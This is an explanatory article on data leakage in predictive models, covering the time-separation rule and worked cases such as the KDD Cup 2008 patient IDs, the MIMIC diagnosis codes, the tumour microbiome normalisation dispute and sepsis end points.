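# Detecting reliance on information a decision system should not be able to use

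## When information is off limits to a decision system

A predictive model is a program that uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something not yet known about it, such as whether a patient will develop pneumonia or a borrower will repay. Hospitals, banks and researchers judge such models mostly by how often their estimates are right on past cases. That method fails when the recorded facts already contain the answer, a fault specialists call leakage. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, give what they call a trivial example: a model that predicts sickness from the number of work days people miss. The model will score well on past cases, but people miss work because they are already sick, so an employer who wanted an early warning would not yet have the data the model needs.

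### Basic terms

A model's inputs are the facts it receives about a case. Its target, or label, is the outcome it should predict. Developers train the model on cases with known outcomes, then score it on held-out test data, which are other such cases that they did not use for training.

A common performance measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the outcome occurred than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The calculation does not depend on where the inputs came from, so a model with a leaked copy of the answer among its inputs can get the same AUROC as one that has found a real early sign.

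Decision time is the moment when someone needs the prediction. A doctor deciding whether to give an incoming patient preventive treatment against pneumonia needs it at admission, so anything the hospital records on day five comes too late to use.

This section needs two more terms for language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. A language model used as a decision aid usually receives documents instead of a table of numbers, and it may also draw on what it retained from its training text. The training cutoff is the date after which that text contains nothing. Developers sometimes use "cutoff" for a different date. The AI company Anthropic's *models overview* lists both a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For one of its models in spring 2026, the first date was January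 2026 and the second was August 2025. The January date is the relevant one for judging whether the outcome of a case could have been in the model's training text. A rationale is the reasoning or explanation that a language model writes along with its answer.

### What makes information legitimate

For Rosset and colleagues, leakage occurs when the way people collect, combine or prepare the data lets in information that helps to predict the target. Three years later, in *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012) dropped the reference to how the information got in and defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". This definition depends almost entirely on the meaning of "legitimately", which no general list of permitted inputs can settle. As Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) argue in *Model validation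 in machine learning*, what counts as leakage depends on the prediction time, the target population and the intended use.

*Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (2026), a paper on meltwater lakes that form on the surface of ice and sometimes drain, lists three routine ways of preparing the lake records. Analysts fill gaps from the observations on either side, smooth each day's value over the days before and after, and attach whole-season statistics to every day. These steps are fine for an inventory of last season's lakes but not for a forecast made on day *t*, even if the data and code are identical, because each step puts information from after day *t* into the forecast's inputs.

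A legitimate predictor need not cause the outcome. Rosset and colleagues accept non-causal associations as long as they are "legitimately useful for prediction". They also hold that causal associations are guaranteed to be legitimate, which seems too generous. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives a counterexample, though not in response to them. The characteristics of the barrel affect a wine's quality, so they belong in an explanation of it, but they are no use for predicting it while the grapes are still on the vine. A cause is a legitimate input only if it is already in place and recorded when the decision is made.

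### The time-separation rule

Rosset and colleagues offer a rule for preventing leakage in predictions about the future. Each case has inputs $x$, a target $y$ and a prediction time $t(x)$. In real use, everything in $x$ is known by $t(x)$, while $y is settled only later, at $t(x) + \Delta t$. The historical cases $(x_i, y_i)$ that train and test the model must follow the same timing. Somebody must have observed every value in $x_i$ by $t(x_i)$, and no later update may have changed it, even if the update had nothing to do with learning $y_i$. They argue that a project that strictly follows this rule has no leakage.

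The condition about later updates is hard to meet because working databases overwrite old values. The same researchers ran into this at IBM, where they were predicting which companies would buy a given product. They used each company's dealings with IBM up to a fixed date, such as the end of 2006, to predict purchases over the following year. Adding text from the companies' websites helped a good deal, but they could get only the current versions of the sites. Sites that mentioned WebSphere, an IBM product, often did so because the company had already bought it. The team deleted the obvious giveaway words by hand and conceded that subtler ones might remain. Hospital billing codes cause a similar problem. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025) points out that they become final only after the patient has gone home.

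Where records carry reliable timestamps, a program can enforce the rule. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which concerns predicting students' results from the logs of online course platforms, sets out one way to do it:

1. Choose a cutoff $t$ and discard every record later than $t$ from each data source. Do this before joining or averaging anything.
2. For each student and each group of inputs, note the latest timestamp among all the records that went into the calculation.
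3. If that timestamp is later than $t$, halt the run.

Data need to be limited to what was available at $t$ before averaging, because an average over the whole term includes data from the end of the term. If a timestamp does not establish that the information was visible at $t$, the strict version of the procedure leaves the field out unless the analyst states an assumption about when it became available.

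### Four reasons for keeping information out

Information is most plainly off limits when it does not exist yet at the time of the decision. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (2026) found seven final models that used the total time the catheter stayed in. The models were nominally meant to predict infection at or near the time of insertion or admission, when nobody can know that total. In one of the underlying studies, the catheter stayed in for 21 days in patients with an infection and 7 days in the others. Wherever the studies reported regression coefficients, this input had the largest weight.

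Information may also be off limits because it was derived from the target or used to create it. Elder Research's *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future* (2021), a consultancy's white paper, describes a neural network that forecast interest-rate changes for a Chicago bank with 95% accuracy. A version of the output variable had accidentally been included among the candidate inputs. The problem is less obvious in kidney medicine, where many studies "predict" chronic kidney disease from the laboratory values that doctors use to define and stage it, according to *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026). Such a model may be useful as an automatic classifier, but its high score is not evidence that it can detect the disease early.

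Some predictive information is an artefact of how people gathered the data. In a 2008 breast-cancer contest, patients' ID numbers helped to predict who had a malignancy, apparently because the organisers had pooled data from several sources. Rosset and colleagues do not always consider this leakage. If a range of ID numbers marks a region where cancer is more common, a model meant for use across those regions may use it, though a direct measure of the region would be better. The ID number is off limits if a patient was given a number in that range because she had cancer.

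The remaining reason is that a rule forbids the information. The law may bar a lender from using an applicant's sex, even if the lender has it on file and it helps to predict repayment. Unlike in the other cases, the information exists at decision time and will still be predictive after the lender starts using the model, so the test score is accurate and doesn't reveal that the model relies on forbidden information. Deleting the column may not help much, because permitted inputs known as proxies can carry the same information.

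These reasons overlap. Sick days, for instance, do not exist before the illness and are also a product of it.

### Faults that resemble leakage

Overfitting happens when a model fits accidents of its training cases that do not recur elsewhere. Held-out data expose it because the model scores lower on them. A leaked input usually passes that test because the held-out cases contain the same leak. Rosset and colleagues warn that leakage can be "highly predictive out-of-sample within the study". *bioLeak* (2026), which presents diagnostic software for biomedical models, likewise notes that inputs downstream of a diagnosis can still cause problems even when the split into training and test data looks well designed.

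A model may also do worse because the population has changed, for example when a second hospital with different patients adopts it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, treat this as a related but distinct limitation. In this case, the original score may have been accurate for the original population. A score that relies on information from after the decision is wrong even for that population, because the model will not have that information when it has to predict.

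Mixing training data with test data is more closely related to using off-limits information. Suppose that an analyst has thousands of columns of noise and a few dozen cases with random labels, uses all the cases to pick the columns that best match the labels, and only then splits the data. In a constructed example, Baygin and colleagues show an accuracy of 93.3%, which falls to 51.7%, roughly chance, when the columns are selected using only the training cases. Most writers reasonably call this leakage too, since the test labels reached the training process. But the fault here is in the evaluation, and splitting the data before selecting the columns fixes it. That would not fix a system that relies on the number of sick days, because that number is not available before the sickness.

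### Kapoor and Narayanan's survey

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage in scientific uses of machine learning into eight types, under three headings.

| Heading | Types |
|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separate | no test set at all; joint pre-processing; joint selection of inputs; duplicate cases |
| Illegitimate inputs | no subtypes, because legitimacy depends on the problem |
| Test data that do not match the scientific claim | temporal leakage; dependence between training and test cases; biased sampling |

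Illegitimate inputs are the type of leakage most relevant to whether a decision system relies on information it should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a study that predicted high blood pressure and included the use of blood-pressure drugs among its inputs. They use "temporal leakage" more narrowly than the usual sense of information from after the decision time. They mean that the test set contains cases older than some of the training data, so the model learned from what was then the future. This matters a great deal for language models, because a test that asks one to "forecast" an event from before its training cutoff has the same defect. The remaining types mostly concern how researchers run an evaluation.

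Their survey found 22 papers that documented such errors in a total of 294 papers across 17 fields. The preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), had put the number at 329. Some of the drop probably reflects a recount, since the preprint attributed 62 faulty papers to one radiology review, while Princeton University's running list under the same title attributes 16 to it. By May 2024 that list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan offer their survey's figure as a lower bound. They did not draw a systematic sample, and most of the reviews they relied on examined only the text of papers, not the code.

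The total is limited evidence about illegitimate inputs, because only seven of the 41 entries on the running list name them among the pitfalls, and several of those seven also name other errors. One of the seven, a review of work in law, found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers.

Leakage can still determine which side of a scientific argument appears to be right. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars for which they could obtain the complete code and data. Four had leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 AUROC in the fourth. One of the four had used inputs that were proxies for the target, and the other three had filled in missing values incorrectly.

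Finding a leaked input in a dataset does not show that it affected any decision, because a model can receive a column and give it no weight. An audit therefore has to establish separately whether the information is present, either in the system's inputs or in its training data, and whether the system uses it, so that changing the information would change the decision. If the system writes a rationale, the audit also has to establish whether the rationale mentions this use.

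## Label leakage, or inputs that carry traces of the answer

Label leakage occurs when an input derives from the target or carries some trace of it. The simplest kind is a copy of the target among the inputs, as in the Chicago bank's interest-rate model, and anyone who spots the copy can delete it. Most documented cases are harder to see. The answer can get into the inputs when someone pools data from several sources, when someone tries to delete the answer and leaves a gap, or when the label and the inputs come from the same calculation.

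### Patient numbers in a breast-cancer contest

In 2008, patient ID numbers helped to predict breast cancer in the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition. Siemens Medical Solutions organised that year's contest and supplied mammogram data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Siemens software had picked out 102,294 suspicious spots in the images and described each with 117 measurements, which the company did not explain. Rosset and colleagues, who won both of the contest's tasks, noticed that the patient numbers fell into three separate ranges with very different rates of cancer.

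| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

The top range could be divided further. In the training data, all 18 of its cancer patients had numbers below 4,870,000, and only three of its healthy patients did. The same pattern held in the test data.

The winners guessed that Siemens had pooled records from different institutions, perhaps a screening centre where few patients have cancer and a treatment hospital where many do. The organisers later explained that they had taken cases from different time periods to get more patients with cancer.

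The leak helped much more in one task than in the other. The first task was to rank the suspicious spots by how likely they were to be malignant. On the team's own held-out data, adding the patient number range raised a simple model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, out of a maximum of 0.1. The second task was to list as many patients as possible who certainly did not have cancer, and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, the team's first report on the contest, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) write that models without the patient number typically put a cancer patient among the first 200 or so names, while models with it typically got to about 1,100 before the first cancer patient appeared. The team submitted 1,020 patients. About 970 patients in the contest's test data had numbers above 4,870,000, and the models with the patient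 number ranked that whole group first, so the winning list consisted mostly of people with high patient numbers.

Deleting the number would not have solved the problem, because if the records came from different sources, the images might differ too, for example in how each machine was calibrated. Perlich and colleagues tested this by taking only the benign spots and trying to predict, from the 117 image measurements, which range the patient's number fell in. They got an AUROC of 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for numbers above 4,870,000. Any reasonable model could therefore infer something about a patient's source, and so about her chance of having cancer, without her number. The team concluded that every entrant had probably benefited without knowing it and that all the reported scores were likely too high.

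### Whether the number could have been legitimate

Rosset and colleagues think that the patient number in this contest depended on whether the patient had cancer. They would allow a model to use a number that only marked a region with more cancer. Looking at the data is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

A cancer rate of 36% is far too high for any region's screening programme. The organisers say it came from their own search for extra cancer cases. Each woman may have received her patient number in the ordinary way, long before her diagnosis, but whether Siemens put her record in the dataset depended on that diagnosis.

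The time-separation rule can miss this kind of leakage, because every value in such a record may be old enough to pass. The rule checks when each value was recorded, but the leakage comes from how the cases were chosen. The patient number could be a legitimate input in one dataset and leakage in another with the same columns and correlations, and only the people who assembled the data can say which is which.

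### The gap left by a deleted diagnosis

In the same year, the data-mining section of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, held a contest to identify the rows of a hospital file that concerned hospital-acquired pneumonia. The organisers supplied four linked tables, three of which had fields for diagnosis codes, so they had to remove the pneumonia codes from all three.

Each row in the hospital file had space for up to four codes. When the organisers removed the pneumonia code, rows that also listed other conditions still looked ordinary, but rows that listed only pneumonia were left with no codes. Many other rows had no codes because they were accounting entries, so missing codes alone did not identify pneumonia. But the organisers had left unchanged another field, which recorded whether the row concerned a medical condition. Any row in the test data that concerned a medical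 condition and had no codes was certain to be a pneumonia case.

Rosset and colleagues won this contest too, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.83 for the runner-up. They estimate that the leak alone would give an AUROC of 0.84. The runner-up's score is close to that, but this doesn't show that its model relied on the leak.

The team found the gap by examining the data and added an input that marked it. With ACORA, a program that builds inputs automatically by summarising linked tables, they got the same 0.88 without the extra input. They concluded that ACORA had probably captured the leak in some other form.

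Even a small change to logistic regression, a standard method, raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88. The team stopped entering the number of codes as a quantity and treated each possible number as a separate category. This let the model give "no codes" its own large weight, whereas with a quantity it can only raise or lower the risk steadily as the number of codes goes up. A developer could easily switch to categories for ordinary reasons, see the improvement and never learn where it came from.

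The organisers' mistake was to edit only the rows that contained the answer, so the edits gave information about the answer. The time-separation rule would have prevented this, but it requires precise timestamps, which the data lacked.

### Autism labels scored from the questionnaire

Sometimes the label is calculated from the inputs. In *Label leakage unmasked*, Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) audited two public datasets that researchers have used to train autism screening models, often with reported accuracies above 95%. One covers 1,054 toddlers and the other 6,075 children, adolescents and adults. Both contain the answers to a ten-item questionnaire, along with age, sex, history of jaundice and family history of autism. The label records whether the person has autistic traits, and it comes from the questionnaire's total score rather than from a clinician.

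The rule is exact in the toddler data, where all 728 toddlers with a score above 3 have a positive label and the other 326 have a negative one. In the second dataset, everyone with a score below 6 has a negative label, but so do 1,076 of the 2,880 people who scored 6 or more. The audit therefore calls this rule approximate, though it may well be exact with a higher threshold. All its errors are false positives, as they would be if the true cutoff were above 6, and models that received the score classified essentially every record in both datasets correctly.

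The audit merged the datasets and trained models on three sets of inputs:

| Inputs | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| total score, ten answers, personal details | 1.000 |
| ten answers, personal details | 0.946 |
| personal details only | 0.766 |

Removing the total score was not enough to prevent leakage, because the ten answers determine that score. Given that, it is surprising that the models in the middle row did not do better, and the audit does not explain why.

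Ben Ammar and Karamti treat 0.766, the score from age, sex, jaundice and family history, as an inflated upper bound. Merging the datasets had created a further leak, much like the one in KDD Cup 2008. About 69% of the toddlers had positive labels, against about 30% of the older group, so a model could do well just by using age to tell which dataset a person came from. When they ran the test within each dataset, the AUROC was 0.615 for toddlers and 0.733 for the older group. When they kept the datasets together but removed age, the AUROC fell to 0.536, which is close to guessing.

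The ten questionnaire answers are off limits here only because the target is the questionnaire's own result. A model that predicts that result from the answers is no use to a clinic, which can add them up itself. The answers would be good inputs if the target were a clinician's diagnosis made independently of the questionnaire. Ben Ammar and Karamti point to work by Sollis, Wall and Washington that tested questionnaire-based models against clinical diagnoses.

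### Microbes in tumours

Data processing can also add traces of the label to the inputs, and the best-known suspected case is still disputed. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), a *Nature* paper by Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues, reported that different cancers contain different microbes. It used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of DNA and RNA sequences from 33 types of tumour. Most of its models identified cancers with 95% to 100% accuracy, and the work helped to launch a company, Micronoma.

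Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalysed the data and reported two faults. One was contamination, not leakage. The original analysis had counted human DNA as bacterial. In one bladder tumour, the number of sequence fragments attributed to *Streptococcus* fell from 327,985 to 1 when Gihawi and colleagues used a cleaner reference database.

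The other fault was in normalisation, the step that adjusts raw counts so that researchers can compare samples from different laboratories. The critics give the example of Hepandensovirus, a virus that infects shrimp. None of the 79 adrenal tumours in the data contained any trace of it. After normalisation, 71 of them had the same value for it, 3.078874655, and only 77 of the roughly 17,500 other samples had a value that low. The original model for adrenal cancer gave this virus more weight than any other microbe.

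To test how well a model could classify tumours using only such values, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 kinds of microbe for which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the study's normalised values and ran the study's own code. A typical model recognised 94% of the tumours of its type (median sensitivity) and correctly rejected 90% of the others (median specificity). Of the 32 models, 14 did at least as well as the study's original models. The critics concluded that normalisation had added information about tumour type to the data, although they could not say exactly where it went wrong.

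The original team defended its work in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), pointing out that the normalisation step never received the cancer type. This doesn't rule out leakage, because the step adjusted for the centre that sequenced each sample, and cancer types were unevenly spread across the centres. In *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) note that ten types, including adrenal cancer, came only from the University of North Carolina, while Washington University supplied only four types. They argue that correcting for the centre therefore introduced information about the cancer type.

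The team's better argument is a test within single centres, where all samples share a source, so the source cannot reveal the cancer type. In each of seven centres, models trained on the raw counts predicted cancer types as well as models trained on the normalised ones. This is good evidence that the models did not need normalisation to tell the cancers apart, but weaker evidence that they relied on microbes to do it, because the critics also argue that most of the raw counts were really human DNA. Sepich-Poore and colleagues reply that they still found distinct microbial signatures after removing human sequences more thoroughly.

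Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, challenge the critics' inference itself. Both are also co-authors of the team's reply. They use a common transformation that handles each sample separately and never sees a label. For microbe $j$ in a given sample, it computes

$$\ln \frac{x_j + \varepsilon}{g}$$

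where $x_j$ is the microbe's share of the sample, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and $g$ is the geometric mean of all the shares in that sample after the same addition. If the microbe is absent from every sample, the result is $\ln \varepsilon - \ln g$, which depends only on the other microbes. If adrenal tumours have a different overall mix of microbes from other tumours, the shrimp-virus column will differ as well, even though nothing has leaked. By the same reasoning, the critics' experiment with zeros was not free of information, because each normalised value could summarise the rest of its sample.

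This is a fair point, and the transformation reproduced a difference between the groups in three of the critics' four examples. But the transformation does not obviously explain why 71 tumours had the same value to nine decimal places, since $g$ should vary from one tumour to the next. Austin and Korem say they have neither validated the original study nor shown that there was no leakage. An empty column that predicts the label after processing is a good reason to examine the processing, but it does not prove that the label leaked into the inputs.

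*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors, but the retraction did not settle the argument about leakage. The notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), says that expert review had confirmed problems with some of the findings and that the corresponding conclusions "are no longer supported". It doesn't mention normalisation or any other cause. Knight later told the *Wall Street Journal* that the retraction was warranted but the main conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

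By then, more than a dozen studies by other researchers had built on the data, according to Gihawi and colleagues. One used the data to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted that study in *Retraction Note* (2025) because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method.

The same normalisation was also used in a later dataset on fungi in tumours. Coster, Margalit and colleagues (2026), in *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*, found that this dataset had largely fixed the inflated counts but still contained false signals. The third most important fungus for telling prostate tumours from normal tissue was absent from 665 of 666 samples, and the remaining sample had a single fragment of it. After normalisation, a simple cutoff on this fungus selected 351 samples, of which 332 (95%) were tumours. This is only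 slightly above the share of tumours among all the samples, which their figures imply was about 90%. Still, the cutoff selected 55% of the tumours and only about 29% of the normal samples, a real difference given that the counts had been almost entirely zeros before normalisation.

### Whether exploiting a leak is cheating

Contest data can reveal the answers even if no column contains a trace of them. The IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge, held on the contest platform Kaggle, gave entrants an anonymized network of users of the photo-sharing site Flickr and asked them to predict which users were connected. In *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011) describe how they won by collecting their own copy of the Flickr network and using it to identify many of the anonymous users in the test set. Once they had identified both users in a pair, they could look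 up whether the two were connected instead of predicting it.

Narayanan and colleagues write that they were able to "game the competition". Rosset and colleagues, who deliberately used both of the 2008 leaks, describe finding leaks as an important part of good data analysis. All three entries counted as wins, and both teams published their methods. *Leakage in data mining* lists the Flickr contest and the 2010 INFORMS contest among several recent "controversies". Earlier contests had leaks too. In KDD Cup 2000 the organisers had left internal testing patterns in the data, and in 2007 their preparation of one task revealed something about the answers to the other.

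The charge of cheating is stronger against the Flickr entry because Narayanan's team got the answers from somewhere else, while the 2008 team used only what the organisers had given everyone. In both cases, the leak also spoiled the comparison of methods that the organisers presumably wanted from the contest.

But ignoring leaks would not have given the organisers a fair ranking. ACORA probably exploited the pneumonia leak without anyone intending it to, and every KDD Cup entrant could have benefited from differences between the image sources. A team that never looks for leaks may submit an equally inflated score without any warning. Deliberate exploitation seems more like discovery than cheating, provided that the team discloses it and does not present the score as evidence that the model works. That last condition matters most for the second KDD Cup task, which Siemens had designed to simulate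 a tool that would spare radiologists from examining healthy women. The winning entry ruled out cancer largely on the basis of patient ID numbers.

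## Temporal leakage, or inputs recorded after the decision

Temporal leakage occurs when a model receives information that did not exist at the time of the decision. This can be hard to prevent even when the database records dates, because a single fact can have several dates, and the one in the analyst's file is often the wrong one for checking whether the information existed by then.

### When it happened, when it was stored, when it changed

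Suppose a nurse draws a patient's blood on Monday morning and the laboratory reports bacteria in it on Tuesday afternoon. The patient had the infection on Monday, but no prediction system could have used the result before Tuesday. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, note that positive microbiology results often arrive more than a day after the blood draw. If the database dates the result to the blood draw, a model tested on predictions made on Monday evening is given Tuesday's result.

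| Time | In this example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| event time | the nurse draws the blood | when the patient was in that state |
| storage time | the result enters the hospital's system | when a model could first have used it |
| last change | the laboratory corrects or confirms the result | when the value took its present form |

A system can use only what is already in the record, so whether an input was available depends on when it was stored. Albu and colleagues recommend dating inputs by storage time, but they date outcomes by when the event occurred, so a bloodstream infection is dated to the blood draw. The same test result can therefore need a later date as an input than as part of the label.

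Later corrections complicate this. Most hospital systems keep no full history of changes, and data extracts rarely include one even when it exists. An analyst who has only the current value and the date of its last change can safely treat the value as available from that date, although this leaves out any earlier version that a live system would have had. Leakage occurs if the analyst pairs the current value with its original date, because the model then gets a corrected result dated before the correction.

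Some newer designs record from the start both when an event occurred and when information about it became available. *Saga* (2026), which models the histories of cancer patients, does this and restricts each prediction to information available when the model makes it.

### Billing codes that predict death

For billing, hospitals summarise each stay in diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Staff can revise the codes during the stay and finalise them only after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Bashar Ramadan and colleagues tested how well these codes alone "predicted" whether a patient died in hospital.

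They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Of these, 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death. They trained three common types of model on the codes from each admission and deliberately left out vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. On held-out admissions the models had AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that used the same database and much more of the patient record.

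The most influential codes explain the high scores. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by 113 and one for a palliative care encounter by 98. Palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status were among the four most important inputs in both of the other models. Doctors record these codes when a patient is dying or already dead, so a model that relies on them cannot give a useful early warning.

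Other codes are harder to interpret. The code for a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important input to one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that a patient whose clinicians document such a minor injury is probably stable. This is a guess, since the ranking does not show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk.

Some of the codes would be legitimate inputs if they came with dates. Doctors know about a broken leg soon after the patient arrives, and they often know about diabetes from earlier visits. But MIMIC-IV contains only the final list of codes, with no timestamps or log of changes, so an analyst can't tell which were there on the first day.

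Keeping only the diagnosis codes flagged "present on admission" does not reliably prevent this leakage. US hospitals use the flag to mark conditions that a patient already had on arrival, but the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that issues the instructions, tells them to assign it after they have assigned the code. The flag is a later judgement about when the disease began. If doctors find a tumour on the fifth day, they may well conclude that the patient had it on arrival, and the flag will be correct. But a model that uses the flagged code for a first-day decision is using a diagnosis that the doctors did not make until the fifth day.

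Ramadan and colleagues also looked at how often researchers make this mistake. They reviewed studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, starting with the most cited per year, until they had found 100 that built prediction models. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, which the documentation for both databases explicitly warns against.

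The count covers only studies based on MIMIC. The researchers suspect that the problem is at least as common with private hospital data, which outsiders cannot inspect, but they say they have no findings to support this. The experiment on deaths also does not show how much the codes inflated the scores of the 37 published models. Measuring that would require retraining each model without the codes.

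A developer who wants diagnoses as inputs can take them from a dated list of the patient's known problems, or from earlier admissions after checking that nobody edited them later in a dispute with an insurer. If the codes have no dates, Albu and colleagues suggest cautiously assuming that they appeared at the end of the stay. *TWICE* (2026), a model that simulates the future course of intensive-care patients, places diagnoses there, so none of its predictions before discharge can use that stay's diagnoses. In *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky*, Bedi, Fries and Shah recommend auditing such simulators for reliance on discharge codes.

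### Websites copied after the sale

IBM's sales model had the same fault, though nothing in its data looked like a late entry. It used company websites as they stood after the purchases it was meant to predict. The team deleted "WebSphere" and other giveaway words, but the storage-time rule would exclude the whole page because the copy was made too late. A purchase could have changed other parts of the site too, such as its job advertisements or its list of suppliers. With a copy saved in December 2006, the team could have kept "WebSphere", because a salesperson could have read the same word at the time.

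When a project cannot separate its data by time, Rosset and colleagues suggest investigating why this is so difficult, since the investigation may expose leaks.

### Records that stop at different points

Information can also leak through the choice of which part of each patient's stay to use. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) describes a common way of preparing data to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers use sepsis patients' records from admission to the onset of sepsis, but they use the other patients' entire stay because those patients have no onset.

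Suppose one patient develops sepsis 20 hours after admission and another goes home well after 60 hours. In the prepared data, "hours since admission" reaches 20 for the first patient and 60 for the second, so a model can learn that a high number means no sepsis. On the ward, it would have to assess both patients at hour 20, when the number is the same. Events that usually happen near discharge, such as taking a patient off a ventilator, reveal the outcome in the same way.

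Checking when each value was stored would not reveal this leak, because every value may have been in the system when the researchers say it was. The outcome affected how someone assembled the data, as it did with the patient numbers in the breast-cancer contest.

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the end point can affect a model's scores. It compares the scores of models trained on MIMIC-IV with and without a correction called onset matching. This correction pairs each patient without sepsis with a randomly chosen sepsis patient whose onset came no later than the end of the non-sepsis patient's record, and uses that onset time as the end point for both.

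Matching lowered the AUROC on MIMIC-IV by 0.14 when the test used a single prediction per patient, six hours before the end point, and by 0.06 when it used a prediction for every hour. On data from intensive-care units in Berlin, matching changed the AUROC little in either test. One possible reason is that sepsis patients had shorter stays than other patients in MIMIC-IV (a median of 0.8 days against 1.7) but longer stays in Berlin (2.0 against 1.0).

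Unequal records can also make a model look worse. In a third type of test, which used only each patient's highest score, matching raised the AUROC by 0.04 on MIMIC-IV and 0.08 in Berlin. A longer record gives a healthy patient more chances to get a high score by accident.

Not all of these differences should be counted as leakage. Do and colleagues prefer hourly scoring without matching, because a system on a ward would score everyone continuously, including stable patients about to go home. Those patients are easy to classify, but scoring them is part of the system's job. The drop of 0.14 is more worrying, because a test that scores patients six hours before sepsis depends on knowing when sepsis will begin, and no hospital has that information.

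### Rebuilding the data as they stood

The general remedy is to reconstruct the information the system would have had at the time of each past decision. The developer sets the decision time without reference to the outcome, then retrieves the version of each value that the system held at that moment. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes this as freezing the information "actually visible at query time". Treatment orders can still cause problems even if they were visible at that time, because they reflect what a clinician already suspects.

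The timing of decisions needs the same care as the timing of inputs. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* concerns systems that learn by trial and reward which treatment to choose. Researchers often force the irregular times of real treatment decisions into a fixed schedule, and systems trained on the resulting data adapt poorly when decisions come at other times. A test on past data does not reveal this problem if researchers have forced the test data into the same schedule.

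Reconstruction is impossible if nobody kept the storage times. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which forecasts a patient's next clinical assessment form, used data with no record of when staff entered or signed the forms, so the delay before a form became available could not be determined. The study instead reports results for two cutoffs on the physiological measurements. One cutoff is six hours before the reference time of the form to be predicted, so the measurements include part of the period that form assesses. The other is 18 hours earlier, at the reference time of the previous form. Reporting both at least lets readers see how much the results depend on the choice of cutoff.

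The most reliable way to learn which information a system would have had when it made a decision is to run it live and save its inputs. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this at the University of Michigan with a model that estimates each inpatient's daily risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium. The model ran for almost a year with its scores hidden from clinicians. Afterwards, they extracted data on the same patients from the hospital's research database and ran the model again on that data.

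| Period | Source of the inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | research database | 0.778 |
| 2020–21 | research database | 0.783 |
| 2020–21 | live system | 0.767 |

The drop of 0.011 between the first and last rows seems to come from the switch to live data rather than from changes in patients or care during the pandemic. On stored data, the model scored 0.005 higher in the second year (middle row), and switching the same patients to live data lowered the score by 0.016. But the difference between live and stored data was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence even for this one model.

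Some of that difference was unrelated to leakage. The live system failed to run on 10 of the 356 days, and 41 of the 46 hospital stays with the largest score disagreements included many days on which it had failed. Other discrepancies are closer to temporal leakage. In the first half of the study, replacing the live medication histories with the versions stored later raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. Supposedly fixed facts, such as body mass index or where a patient lived, could also change as staff updated the record during a stay.

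Data typically took between a day and a week to reach the research database, which was too slow for daily predictions, so the team built a second route with its own software and tables that delivered most data within eight hours. They also had to find another way to identify inpatients, because the codes they had used for this in the stored data could change over time. A value may be in the hospital's main system for days before it reaches the database that a model reads, so the relevant storage time is the one in the system that will supply the model.

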